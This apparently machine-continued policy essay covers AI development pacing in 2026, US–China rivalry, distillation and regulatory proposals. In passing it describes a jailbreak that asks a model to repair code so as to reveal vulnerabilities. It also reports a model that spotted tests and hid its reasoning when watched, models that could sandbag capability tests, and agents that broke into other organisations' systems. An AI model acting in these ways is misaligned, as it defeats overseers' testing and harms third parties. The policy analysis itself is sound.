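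The administration's stated reason was a *jailbreak* (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported to it. Officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to withdraw Fable, but they thought he was not taking the problem seriously enough. They later said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

Mowshowitz argues that no such fix was possible. By his account, the jailbreak was to give Fable some code and ask it to repair the faults. An attacker could work out from the repairs where the original code was weak, even though Fable would refuse a direct request to hack a server. Anthropic could eliminate the jailbreak, he says, only by making Fable much worse at programming or by no longer trying to block such requests. He adds that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both stayed on sale, easily found the same weaknesses.

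Mowshowitz is a critic of the order, and officials may have had evidence they did not publish. Their concern about attackers was also reasonable, and the same concern had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview that spring. Officials who suspect a serious flaw can't always wait for the developer to agree. But if older models on sale could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers from using this method.

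The shutdown was temporary, and by 1 September Anthropic had released an updated version, Fable 5.1. During the shutdown, Anthropic lost its main advantage over its rivals, because Fable had scored well above every other model on Artificial Analysis's index. Without Fable, Anthropic had Opus 4.8, which scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5 and was slower and considerably more expensive.

An order against one developer affects competition much as unilateral restraint does, except that the developer has not chosen it. The government later restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, which spread the burden more evenly. But it still acted case by case, and Anthropic had particular reason to worry about officials' discretion after Lin found that the government had retaliated against it in February. A published test for dangerous cyber abilities, applied to every model on sale, would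 have shown whether Fable was more dangerous than GPT-5.5 and what Anthropic had to change.

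## Rivalry between the United States and China: DeepSeek and the response to it

The administration that took Claude Fable 5 out of use in June 2026 also maintains that American developers must not slow down, because China would overtake them. Much of that fear dates from 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for just $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

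The price DeepSeek had published was misleading because it covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. But R1 came close to OpenAI's best public models, which few people had expected from a Chinese company.

### What OpenAI released after R1

On 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini. The date is poor evidence that OpenAI rushed the release, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in a couple of weeks.

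R1 may have had more influence on the terms of o3-mini's release. On 23 January, while people were downloading DeepSeek's free app, Altman announced that ChatGPT's free users would get o3-mini too. In February OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek had done with R1 from the start. o3-mini scored 141.0 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scored 139.3, a difference within the margin of error, so OpenAI had reason to compete on price and openness.

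OpenAI also released a research agent in early February, GPT-4.5 at the end of that month and o3 in April. It never said which release dates it had moved. If R1 led OpenAI to shorten any model's testing, that model was most likely o3, but the people who described o3's hurried tests blamed competition with American companies.

The clearest response was OpenAI's return to open-weight models. On 31 January Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing course was not its top priority. OpenAI had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. It announced a new open model in March 2025 and then postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests. It trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "high" risk level.

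OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Its larger version scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as R1 in January and well below Alibaba's newest open model, which scored 145.3. GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150. DeepSeek's success led OpenAI to release an open model, but OpenAI took the time to test it and chose one that would take few customers from its best product.

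### One release, several policy arguments

American companies drew different lessons from R1, and each company's lesson suited its business. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. He concluded that limits on chip exports had become even more important. Anthropic pressed the White House for stronger limits that March, and Semafor noted that this set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. Such limits hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but also reduce the number of customers Nvidia can sell to.

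In a submission to the White House the same month, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that the American lead was narrowing. It used these claims to argue for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work. Trump had called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In his AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, he told CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate Chinese models.

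R1 could not settle the argument about chip controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules and could sell there until October 2023. The model showed how much a good team could do with legal chips somewhat worse than the best, but it came too early to show what would happen once those chips ran out.

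### How chip limits shaped Chinese research

A developer with few chips gains a lot from methods that save computation. One is the *mixture of experts*, a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each fragment of text. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. DeepSeek combined this design with less precise arithmetic and methods that use less memory.

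DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, suggests how large these savings are. CAISI compared it on seven tests with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that offered the best value. V4 was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but was about eight months behind the leading American models.

Efficiency is therefore a strength, but the advantage doesn't last once a company publishes its methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that American developers can adopt Chinese methods and have enough compute to run more experiments of their own. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

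Washington has since made renting harder. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's next chip has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and about a fifth of its memory speed. The move will therefore set developers back at first, but each one that completes it reduces Washington's leverage.

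### Why Chinese companies give models away

Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. Because people can run these models on their own machines, the developers gain users they lack the chips to serve. They also gain users who distrust servers in China. A European bank that would never send its records to one, for example, can run a Chinese model in its own building. Programmers who build products on a model also tend to stay with its later versions.

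The drawback of open weights is low income. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the Chinese industry may stay unprofitable until 2030 because competition among more than 1,100 language models there has started a price war. Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen 4 model closed. Open weights seem to be mainly a strategy for companies that are behind, as they were for Meta in 2023, and a company may drop the strategy once it has something it can sell.

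Chinese developers don't appear to be slowing down. Nikkei counted 16 models from 10 leading Chinese companies in September 2026, the month of Amodei's first essay on pacing, according to NDTV. It puts the American total at 10 to 12 or more from five companies. By these counts, the Chinese companies released fewer models each, but the American figure includes variants of the same model, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Companies in both countries released many models that month.

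Competition to release open models also makes safety flaws harder to correct than in closed models, because developers such as DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

### What Chinese developers must test

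Chinese law on releasing chatbots is stricter than American federal law. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has usually had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions about prohibited content, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The developer also prepares 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

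These tests mostly cover what a model tells the public, including on politics, discrimination and privacy. They provide much less evidence about whether it could help make a weapon or break out of a test. The rules also exempt research and other work that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they leave in-house use as unsupervised as it is in the United States.

Chinese developers have made limited voluntary promises about safety. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 but had apparently not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised an industry alliance that they would test their models for dangers and be more open about them. They did not agree on a level of capability at which any of them would stop. DeepSeek's original paper on R1 contained no safety evaluation. The company added one to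 the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. American developers have also published test results late, though usually by weeks rather than months.

### Distillation and what it does to a lead

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The stronger "teacher" model answers questions or carries out tasks, the developer keeps the good examples, and the "student" model learns to imitate them. In one Chinese project from 2024, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this and similar projects. It adds that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but can't reproduce everything a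 leading model can do.

The dispute over distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is about scale and permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, and accused Alibaba in September of collecting 151 million. American agencies then issued a joint warning. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was applying a double standard.

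An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap with the United States. People familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. The Institute for Progress roughly estimates that 16 times the compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence for the second figure is thin, since much of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.

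If the estimate is roughly right, part of the American lead disappears each time an American company releases a model, because rivals can learn from its answers. Developers have tried to prevent this by hiding their models' chains of thought. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But resellers still provide access to Claude in China. Even when an agent's reasoning is hidden, its actions on a customer's computer remain visible, and those actions are what a rival needs to train a model to program.

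### How large the American lead is

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Best Chinese and American models |
| CAISI, 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Chinese open models and leading closed models |
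| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A forecast after new limits on chips and distillation |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | 3% | Scores on one set of tests |

Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, based on a public leaderboard where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. Because the leaderboard's scale has no natural zero, a percentage of the score means little. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in conversation, and it doesn't show how the models compare on long programming tasks.

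Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but they usually depend on release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often use their best models in-house before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened in the autumn. On Artificial Analysis's index in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A fair summary is that the American lead is six to nine months.

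### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, also put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". At a press conference on 20 November, Trump repeated that whoever wins in super intelligence, his term for AI, wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Amodei accepts that a slowdown must be shorter than the lead. He wants to lengthen the lead with export controls and then use some of it for safety.

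The measures that developers have tried are small by comparison. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A 60- to 90-day waiting period for every American model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. On these estimates, both delays would fit within a seven-month lead, although the delay in automating office work could use up more than two-thirds of it.

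That calculation assumes China would keep its present pace, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt this. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about as long for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Cutting compute would shrink the lead more. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so on the Institute for Progress's figures each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American developers halved their compute, a 13-month lead would shrink to 9.75 months. Distillation would then reduce it to between three and five months, depending on whether Chinese developers still gained 6.5 months from it or closed only half the lead. If American developers cut their compute to a quarter, the lead could vanish.

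An American slowdown of a few weeks or months therefore wouldn't let China take the lead, but one of several years probably would unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown of years, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He criticises Amodei for writing as though an American slowdown could make the risks very small.

The leading American developers are so close together that if one paused alone, another would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The risk of falling behind China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long national slowdown than against one company spending another month on tests.

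Qian doubts that any American lead over China would feel long enough. She argues that Americans who worry about China keep finding new advantages for it, such as electricity or talent, when its models are behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into compute. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If she is right, a longer lead may not persuade anyone in Washington to give up part of it, which is a weakness in Amodei's plan.

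### Whether both governments are in the same race

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, because they can turn it into lasting strategic power. Chinese policy has mostly aimed to put AI to use instead. In April 2026 the researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Beijing's national programmes were designed to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government. That January, eight Chinese agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages distillation because small, cheap models suit factories.

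This difference has limits. Chinese military and security agencies also want AI, and some Chinese executives talk about superintelligence much as American ones do. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive called it the ultimate goal. The Chinese government could also change its position if AI began to speed up AI research.

The American government doesn't always act as though every month counts. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the rules had allowed. He has since suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained about delays in restricting others. Officials who thought a few months would decide the century would probably not sell their rival the means to catch up. They have good commercial and diplomatic reasons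 to do so, which suggests that trade sometimes matters more to them than the race.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which closely match, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

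Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That is broader than the statement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account. The Chinese summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer and says only that both countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

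None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States had announced its new chip rule three days before the summit, and China had threatened countermeasures, so each side is still trying to gain an advantage over the other while they talk. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a state attack, and a prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the two governments would use the channel to report accidents, and neither would learn how capable the other's unreleased models are, so it would add little of the visibility on which restraint depends in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Exchanging test methods would be a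 first step towards that visibility, but only if the governments later exchanged results.

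## Where in development restraint would have most effect

The United States and China have not agreed to limit how fast either develops AI, and American companies have no agreement on pace among themselves. People who want a limit disagree about where to put it. A rule could restrict the compute used for research, the start of training runs, the use of models inside the company, or the sale of those models. The choice matters because a developer that has to slow down at one stage may do more at another.

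The table compares the stages by how much danger a developer can still avoid, whether outsiders can check compliance, how many companies must comply, what a company loses by acting alone, and where that company can redirect its effort.

| Stage | Danger still avoidable | Can outsiders check? | Who must comply? | Loss from acting alone | Where effort can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Nearly all, but it is hard to tell which projects are dangerous | Only from internal records | Each company that does so helps | Small at first, then growing | Contractors, or work labelled as safety |
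| Pretraining | Nearly all from the new model | Partly, because large runs need many chips | Each company that does so helps | Small for weeks, large for many months | Reinforcement learning and better methods |
| Reinforcement learning | Bad habits the model has not yet learned | Only from internal records | Each company that does so helps | Weeks of progress | Smaller runs |
| Testing | Whatever the tests reveal | Yes, if outsiders run the tests | Each company that does so helps | Days or weeks of sales | Training the next model |
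| Internal use | Faults passed on to the next model, and accidents in-house | Only from internal records | Each company that does so helps | Small for a short wait | Older models and checkpoints |
| Release | Misuse by customers and criminals | Yes, easily | Nearly every company with a comparable model | Months of sales | Internal use |

The number of companies that must show restraint depends on the kind of danger. One developer acting alone can reduce the risk of losing control of a model by being careful, but criminals can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

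By these tests, the most promising point for restraint is after training ends and before the developer starts using the model in its own research. The developer can then examine the finished model before it influences its successor. A check at that point comes too late for a model that misbehaves during training, as one of OpenAI's did in September 2026, so training needs its own safeguards. Outsiders also can't tell when training has ended unless the company gives them access.

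### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei outlines a law with five principles, which apply to different stages. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company must assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and must report serious incidents.
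2. **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them, as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build later ones.
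5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency sets capability thresholds. A company may not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety has improved to match.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. The fifth principle is the hardest to judge because Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, which could be strict enough to stop development for years or so loose that they never stop it.

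OpenAI's position changed considerably during 2026. In June, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it proposed that CAISI, the government's testing centre, be required to evaluate the most capable models but "not approve or block deployments". By September it was asking Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control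 of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* fragments is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that developers promise not to go below. Developers track perplexity throughout pretraining and would see the limit coming. But the score depends on the text and on how the software splits it into fragments, so companies would need a common test. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction. A limit on perplexity alone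 would leave developers free to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and preventing that would depend on Pachocki's unnamed "other measurements".

Companies that agree on such limits may also violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause among the ways developers could cooperate and examines the risk that regulators would see such cooperation as a restriction on output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic asked the government for guidance on this in 2024, and in September 2026 Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

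Agreements between developers deserve antitrust scrutiny because companies that agree to release fewer models can also keep their prices higher. Any exemption from Congress should cover only the safety limit itself, and officials should supervise the companies' talks. A law that binds every developer largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey it have not made a deal with each other. A promise that one company makes on its own, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, largely avoids it too.

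### Checks at release and liability afterwards

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, argues for leaving development alone and checking models more strictly before release. It compares AI developers with drug companies, which handle dangerous compounds in their laboratories but must show that a drug is safe before pharmacies can sell it.

The comparison with drugs also supports checks before release. Drug companies normally need permission before they first give an experimental drug to people, often years before they sell it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests, whereas a compound can't leave the laboratory by itself. Requiring approval for release helps against misuse, but a developer waiting for approval can still use the model to build the next one.

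A different weakness of mandatory tests is that their results can be inconclusive. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that required tests but didn't cover inconclusive results would have allowed this. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a developer may proceed unless a test finds danger, or must wait until it has good evidence of safety.

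David Sacks opposes any agency that would approve AI models. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicts long queues. He also accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting those with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, adds that large restaurant chains cope more easily with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

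The comparison with restaurants is generous, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of chips. Exemptions protect start-ups, but a company that grows past the limit could face a sudden bill. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 5% if it earns $1 billion. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by phasing in duties as companies grow or by paying for some of the tests. Sacks's criticism, like Le Pogam's, is weaker when applied to a waiting period.

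Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can influence every stage because a court can trace harm back to training or internal use as well as to a sale. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the regulations. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Liability is a weak deterrent against very large disasters, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a shortcut that adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so if the shortcut is worth $3 billion to the company, it gains on average by taking it. Liability works better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, where victims can prove what happened and the company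 can afford to pay.

### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a documented argument, open to review, that a given training run or deployment is acceptably safe. If a regulator demands one before training, the developer has to deal with the danger before it has built the model or spent much money on it. But before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, so the developer would have to include plans for surprises, such as a model that turns out more capable than expected, and specify who can stop the run.

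AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more ambitious version. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and impose a ceiling, perhaps 1% a month. In the example that supplied Gan's figures, an 18-month race carries a 75% risk, which the ceiling reduces to about 40%.

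If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. If a slower pace stretches the period to 30 months, the combined risk rises to 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or 60%. A monthly ceiling on risk therefore has to fall as development slows, or the added months of risk could cancel much of the benefit of a long slowdown. The authors acknowledge that 1% is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

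A ceiling on risk rewards safety improvements more directly than a limit on speed does. A company could use a less efficient but safer design, or withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor, and then be allowed to go faster. But the ceiling depends on risk estimates that nobody can check against past disasters. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked, which is a realistic concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

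### Caps on compute for research

A cap on research compute relies less on judgement. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money from their existing models. If the government raised the customer share to 100%, the cap would become a temporary pause.

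Because safety research is hard to define, one proposal is to require companies to publish it. A developer that labeled capability work as safety research would then pay for all the compute and have to share the results with its competitors. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once the publication rules worked, since too much openness could make researchers avoid experiments that reveal the company's own designs.

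Developers would still move some effort elsewhere. A developer could pay an outside company to generate training data, so the proposal forbids developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' records. Staff could also keep finding more efficient methods by hand. The authors assume that published safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute. Under the square-root assumption in Gan's model, cutting research from 50% to 10% of compute would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 28 months.

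A fixed percentage also restrains companies less as they buy more chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, after about 20 months 5% of it will be as much as 50% was at the start. The AI Futures Project admits that most of the extra time would come early, when models are less capable, even though time is more valuable later. It therefore wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

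The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that restraint in AI development would be hard to verify. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them, and later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre training a new model, however, looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

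This objection is stronger against a treaty than against a domestic law. An auditor with access to a company's systems can see which team used which chips and for what, and employees can report false records. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it prefers auditors. It expects inspectors verifying a treaty to need special hardware, such as devices that monitor traffic on a data centre's network.

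### How much time each delay buys

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The simulation also covers Anthropic's 14-day wait, and the table compares Lifland's estimates for that wait with those for the pretraining delay and the longer wait.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
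|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Starting the run six weeks late causes so little delay because staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when the run begins. A waiting period slows the research itself, because scientists have to work with a weaker assistant. By the second milestone, the total delay is nearly twice as long as the wait, presumably because slower research at one step also postpones the models that would have sped up later steps.

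The comparison slightly favors the 14-day wait, which applies throughout the takeoff, while the pretraining delay happens only once. If Anthropic postponed six runs by six weeks each, and every delay had the same effect, they would add 12 to 18 days in total. That is about what the 14-day wait adds by the first milestone, but it would require 36 weeks of postponed training. A pretraining delay may also have benefits beyond the days it adds if Anthropic uses the time to protect the model against theft.

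These estimates are very uncertain and depend on how much AI speeds up research, which METR could measure only roughly, even from inside Anthropic. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version of the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably achieve less.

The AI Futures Project would go further and let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If the newest model doubles the speed of research and one from nine months earlier makes it 1.3 times as fast, the rule cuts the pace by 35%. If the newest model makes research only 1.1 times as fast and the older one 1.05 times, the rule cuts the pace by less than 5%. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object to the rule, because it would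 slow research only slightly if they were right.

Under the rule, a company could sell a new model to the public months before using it in its own research. The AI Futures Project welcomes this because society would see new abilities sooner. But Chinese developers, who unlike American rivals would not be subject to the rule, could use the model for research or train on its answers while its maker was still waiting.

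ChinaTalk suggests combining limits on compute with release delays, which it expects to hurt the American lead less. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It adds that racing ahead with poor security could let Chinese spies steal the most capable models soon after American companies built them. An internal delay therefore works best with good protection against theft and some control over who can use the new model.

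### Compute caps or capability thresholds

Amodei and Lifland agree about waiting periods but disagree about compute. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on compute because he wants to stop models that become more dangerous without becoming safer. *The New Indian Express* notes that in September he had warned that companies might get around limits on inputs. OpenAI's proposal resembles his, since Pachocki would stop developers at a measured level until they could monitor AI better.

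In principle, capability thresholds suit the danger better than compute caps. As methods improve, a company can build the same model with less compute, so a cap that is strict today may be loose next year. A threshold doesn't loosen in this way, and it lets companies continue once they have solved the safety problem. It would also let companies that are behind catch up, so it would do little to protect the leaders.

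A threshold works only if someone can measure both a model's capability and the quality of its monitoring. Models may recognise capability tests, and a company could train a model to do badly on them. It is even harder to say how much monitoring must improve before a model twice as capable is safe, and a company close to the limit would have billions of dollars at stake in the answer. Auditors can count compute more easily, and the same percentage applies to every company, so officials have less room to favour one.

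The AI Futures Project's preference seems to depend on timing. It called ceilings on risk its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that they needed preparation. In December, Lifland directed readers to a post arguing against pacing based on safety cases "right now". A compute cap is the better choice if the government has to act within weeks, because auditors could start with the records companies already keep. Thresholds could replace the cap once evaluators had shown that different teams reached similar results for the same model.

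The two sides also differ over how much time safety needs. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. His colleagues disagree about whether starting to slow down sharply today would be clearly good, partly because their estimates of when AI will fully automate programming range from 2027 to 2030. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But a slowdown could postpone new cures for diseases, according to an essay on the blog Noahpinion. That harm grows with the length of the delay, which is a reason to prefer measures that allow more time near the most dangerous steps over ones that slow everything equally.

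### The stages that existing rules leave free

Existing rules mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. They set few limits on what a company does before release.

| Rule | Main requirements | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Much research and development before a model reaches the European market |
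| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The pace of research, the start of training and the decision to use a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | The pace of research, the start of training and the decision to use a model |
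| White House Accord | Four layers of safety controls and audits, all voluntary | The pace of development |

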